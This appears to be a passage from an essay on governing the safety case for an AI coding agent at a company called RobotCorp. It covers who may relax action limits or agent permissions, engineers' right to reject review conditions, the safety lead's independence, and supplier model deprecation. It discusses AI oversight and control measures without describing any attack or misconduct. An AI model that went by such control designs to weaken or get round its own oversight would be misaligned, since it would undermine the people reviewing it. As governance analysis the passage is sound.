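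Relaxing a condition should be harder. A manager who wants to raise the action limit, shorten the reviews or give the agent a new permission should need the safety lead's agreement and new evidence. RobotCorp would lose perhaps a day of the agent's work to an unnecessary stop, whereas a dangerous fault could stay in a shipped robot for years.

Engineers must also be able to reject a condition they cannot keep. If the safety case calls for 20 hours of review and the team will never have more than 12, the review manager should be able to send the entry back to its author. The 90% claim would then stay suspended until someone found more staff, reduced the agent's work or rewrote the claim. Haddon-Cave recommended giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role in writing and maintaining these documents, and the right to reject conditions would give them some authority in that role.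 He also reports that executives who gave evidence on Ladbroke Grove were surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions had been.

These powers are more important because RobotCorp's decision-maker is the head of product development, who is supposed to accelerate development and would also judge whether the controls that slow it down are worth the money. The safety lead should report to someone else and be able to block a deployment. In their trial, Barrett and colleagues record a related doubt about how human overseers will behave under pressure to get through more work.

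RobotCorp cannot stop a supplier from withdrawing a model version. If the supplier gives two weeks' notice of a replacement and RobotCorp needs three weeks to test it, the company's programmers will be without the agent for at least a week.
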